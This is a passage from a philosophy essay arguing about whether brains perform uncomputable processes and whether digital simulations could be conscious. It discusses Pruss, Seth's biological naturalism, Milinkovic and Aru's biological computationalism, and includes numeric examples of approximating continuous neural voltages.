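For example, the voltage of a cone in the eye varies by less than 100 millivolts, with noise of about 1 millivolt. Suppose a digital copy rounds the voltage to the nearest hundredth of a millivolt, an error of at most 0.005 millivolts, and then adds noise of the same kind. An observer who guessed from a single noisy reading whether it came from the original or the copy would be right at most 50.1% of the time.

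An observer who pooled readings from all six million cones could do much better, because the small errors add up. But rounding to 0.00001 millivolts, which takes 24 binary digits per cone, brings this observer back down to 50.3% or less. Each further digit offsets a fourfold increase in the number of readings, so twenty readings a second for eighty years would require about 18 more digits, or 42 in all, which is well within what ordinary computers use.

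This reply is convincing about what Maria can do, remember or tell apart. It can't satisfy a defender who insists that differences too small to have any reliable effect are still part of her experience, but that defender needs another reason for step 2.

The reply also fails for an uncomputable process. If Maria's brain contained an oracle for the halting problem, no increase in precision would help, because the answers are yes or no. A program that always gives an answer must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and it would then solve the halting problem. So no program can approximate an uncomputable yes-or-no function in the way that computable lengths can approximate an uncomputable length as closely as anyone likes.

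In 2024, Pruss included approximation in his definition of computationalism. On his version, if a Turing machine with enough memory simulates a normal adult human accurately enough, the simulated body would be disposed to behave like the real one, as far as anyone could observe at an everyday scale. The simulation would also have mental states analogous to the human's, with no soul or anything else nonphysical added.

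The word "analogous" allows felt qualities to depend on what a body is made of, so that a silicon version would see red differently. The definition also covers only human beings. Pruss thinks it plausible that there could be minds that do what no Turing machine can, perhaps in a world with different laws of nature. He notes that a physicalist can reject this kind of computationalism, for instance by holding that felt qualities require real carbon. He adds that someone who believes in souls can accept it if a program can simulate what the soul does.

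This definition is useful here because it requires accuracy, not exactness. It would still work if Maria had uncomputable states, provided that some finite degree of accuracy was enough. But a computationalist should add that a sufficiently accurate simulation is possible. If an uncomputable process controlled human behaviour, no simulation would be accurate enough, and any claim about what such a simulation would be like would be trivially true. The definition also fits badly with Pruss's earlier suggestion, from his argument about removing atoms, that functionalists should tie experiences to analog states, because a digital simulation represents analog states without having them.

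### Analog and neural computation

Another option is to say that the brain computes, but not digitally. Maley defines analog representation as one magnitude standing directly for another, as the height of a mercury column stands for the temperature. Campero and colleagues report that digital representation takes an extra step. On a display showing "21", the lit segments stand for the digits 2 and 1, which stand for a number, so a reader can ignore exactly how bright the segments are.

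Brains don't fit neatly into either category. Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar have argued that neural computation is a third kind. A string of digits has a definite number of places, each with a definite symbol in it. A series of spikes has no such places, even though each spike, like a digit, is all-or-nothing. The next neuron responds to the rate and timing of the spikes, and both can vary continuously. As the neuroscientist Anil Seth reports in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Piccinini concludes that neural computation mixes continuous and discrete signals and depends more on its material than artificial neural networks do.

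If this is right, computationalism is true in a broad sense, and a digital computer doesn't do the same kind of computing as a brain. But it doesn't follow that brains do anything uncomputable. Some analog representations, such as the stack of coins, aren't continuous, and the continuous ones are usually easy to compute to any precision.

For example, if nothing drives a nerve cell, its voltage drifts back towards its resting level at a rate proportional to the remaining difference. Suppose the difference starts at 1 and we take as the unit of time the period in which it would reach 0 if it kept falling at its initial speed. After one unit, the exact difference is 1/*e*, or 0.36788 to five places. A program can approximate this by cutting the time into *n* equal steps and reducing the difference by a fraction 1/*n* at each step, which gives (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ:

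| Steps | Result | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.34868 | 0.01920 |
| 100 | 0.36603 | 0.00185 |
| 1,000 | 0.36770 | 0.00018 |

Ten times as many steps give about a tenth of the error, and with *n* steps the error is always less than 0.2/*n* once *n* is at least ten. The program therefore approximates the value with a known bound on its error, as computing a real number requires. The process is computable even though the cell's voltage is continuous and its exact value at most moments is uncomputable.

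To compute what a Turing machine can't, an analog system needs something special, such as a constant that encodes the answers to the halting problem and can be read to unlimited precision, or an operation that detects when two quantities are exactly equal. Campero and colleagues write that analog computers can solve some differential equations that discrete systems can't, citing Pour-El and Richards. This overstates the result, because in the wave example the uncomputable number was already present in the starting slopes, and nobody has an analog computer that could deliver its digits. They make a more defensible claim when they add that we don't yet know whether brains compute anything that digital computers can't, or whether consciousness would need it.

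### Biological naturalism

Since 2025, continuity and uncomputability have again become part of the debate about whether digital computers could be conscious. One objection to conscious computers is that a digital machine cannot simulate what the brain does. Another is that it can, but that simulating consciousness is not the same as having it. Only the first objection depends on what Turing machines can compute.

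Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He points out that some functions lie beyond Turing computation, such as those involving continuous variables, random elements or unlimited sensitivity to starting conditions. He suggests that brains might work in ways that Turing machines can't exactly reproduce, through electromagnetic fields, precise timing or chemicals that spread freely between cells. He uses Piccinini's term "non-computational functionalism" for the view that mental states depend on functions beyond Turing computation.

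The list is too broad. Halving a length is a function of a continuous variable, and a Turing machine can compute it to any precision for any input. It can't print all the digits of the answer, but it can't do that for 1/3 either. Chaotic systems are a more serious case, because a small rounding error soon leads to a completely different outcome. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that consciousness is uncomputable because it depends on a chaotic coupling of brain, body and surroundings that computers can only approximate. But noise would make a brain's activity diverge just as quickly. If we could restart Maria's brain twice from the same state, the two runs would soon differ. A simulation that differs from both runs in the same sort of way matches her brain as well as the two runs match each other.

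Seth doesn't rely on this part of the case, and he notes that his arguments are compatible with the modest physical version of the Church–Turing thesis. His main reasons concern life. The brain evolved to keep a body alive by predicting and regulating its internal condition, and each neuron also works to keep itself alive. Some spikes, for example, seem to protect the neuron that fires them from harmful chemicals. Seth concludes that what a brain does can't be separated from what it is, which he argues makes it less likely that silicon could do the same.

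Seth also states the second objection clearly. Simulating something is guaranteed to produce it only if computation is enough for it, as it is for arithmetic but not for rain. Claiming that computation is enough for consciousness assumes computational functionalism, which is the point in dispute. He applies this even to exact simulations, so the objection would still hold if someone proved that a program could simulate every process in the brain exactly.

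The computationalist can accept the principle and hold that consciousness is like arithmetic in this respect. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. Seth is right that nobody has shown that biology is unnecessary. His objection means that a simulated brain isn't guaranteed to have experience, but it isn't evidence that one would lack it.

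### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru want a position between computational functionalism and biological naturalism. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they call it biological computationalism and give three features of the kind of computation that brains carry out:

- It is hybrid. Separate events, such as spikes, shape continuous processes, such as changing voltages and chemical gradients, and those processes shape the events in turn.
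- It has no clean boundary between software and hardware. What happens in an ion channel, a branch of a neuron and a whole network all belong to the same causal story.
- Energy constrains it. The brain has to run on a small supply, and this affects what it can represent and how it learns.

They conclude that in brains "the algorithm is the substrate". If consciousness depends on this kind of computation, making digital programs more capable may never produce it. They don't claim that living tissue is required, since a machine made of other materials could have the same three features.

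None of the three features is uncomputable. The hybrid feature comes closest because it includes continuous quantities, but a program can track a voltage between spikes, as it did the drifting voltage above, and record the spikes. Milinkovic and Aru actually object that a digital computer only simulates these processes, whereas a brain goes through them in physical time. This is a version of the second objection, stated in terms of computation.

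Their point about software and hardware does give computationalists an objection to answer. Adrian Thompson's work in the 1990s illustrates it. He used a process modelled on natural selection to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. Seth recounts that some of the resulting designs depended on where the components were relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Anyone who copied only the wiring diagram would have lost whatever made these circuits work.

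But a simulation that included the layout and the temperature could still have predicted what Thompson's chips would do. When small details matter, the computationalist can move to a finer level of description and claim that the mind depends on the computation at that level, but then fewer things could have the same mind. A computationalist who has to go down to individual ion channels can no longer say that the brain's program would run on any computer with enough memory and a rough outline of the wiring. NESS (2025), a New England sceptics' website, responded to Milinkovic and Aru that the debate is mainly about degree. That seems right about the level of detail, but whether a digital machine that had every detail would be conscious is not a matter of degree in the same way.

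Campero and colleagues add that an argument against strictly digital consciousness leaves other artificial minds possible. Engineers already build neuromorphic chips, some of which compute with continuously varying voltages as neurons do. Such a chip could be hybrid in the way Milinkovic and Aru require, but it would also be noisy and would need only a limited number of distinguishable voltages to work. So even if Milinkovic and Aru are right that consciousness needs continuous processes, a mind need not have a separate state for every exact value, and Maria's experience of a 10.1-centimetre line could still be the same as her experience of a line one nanometre longer.
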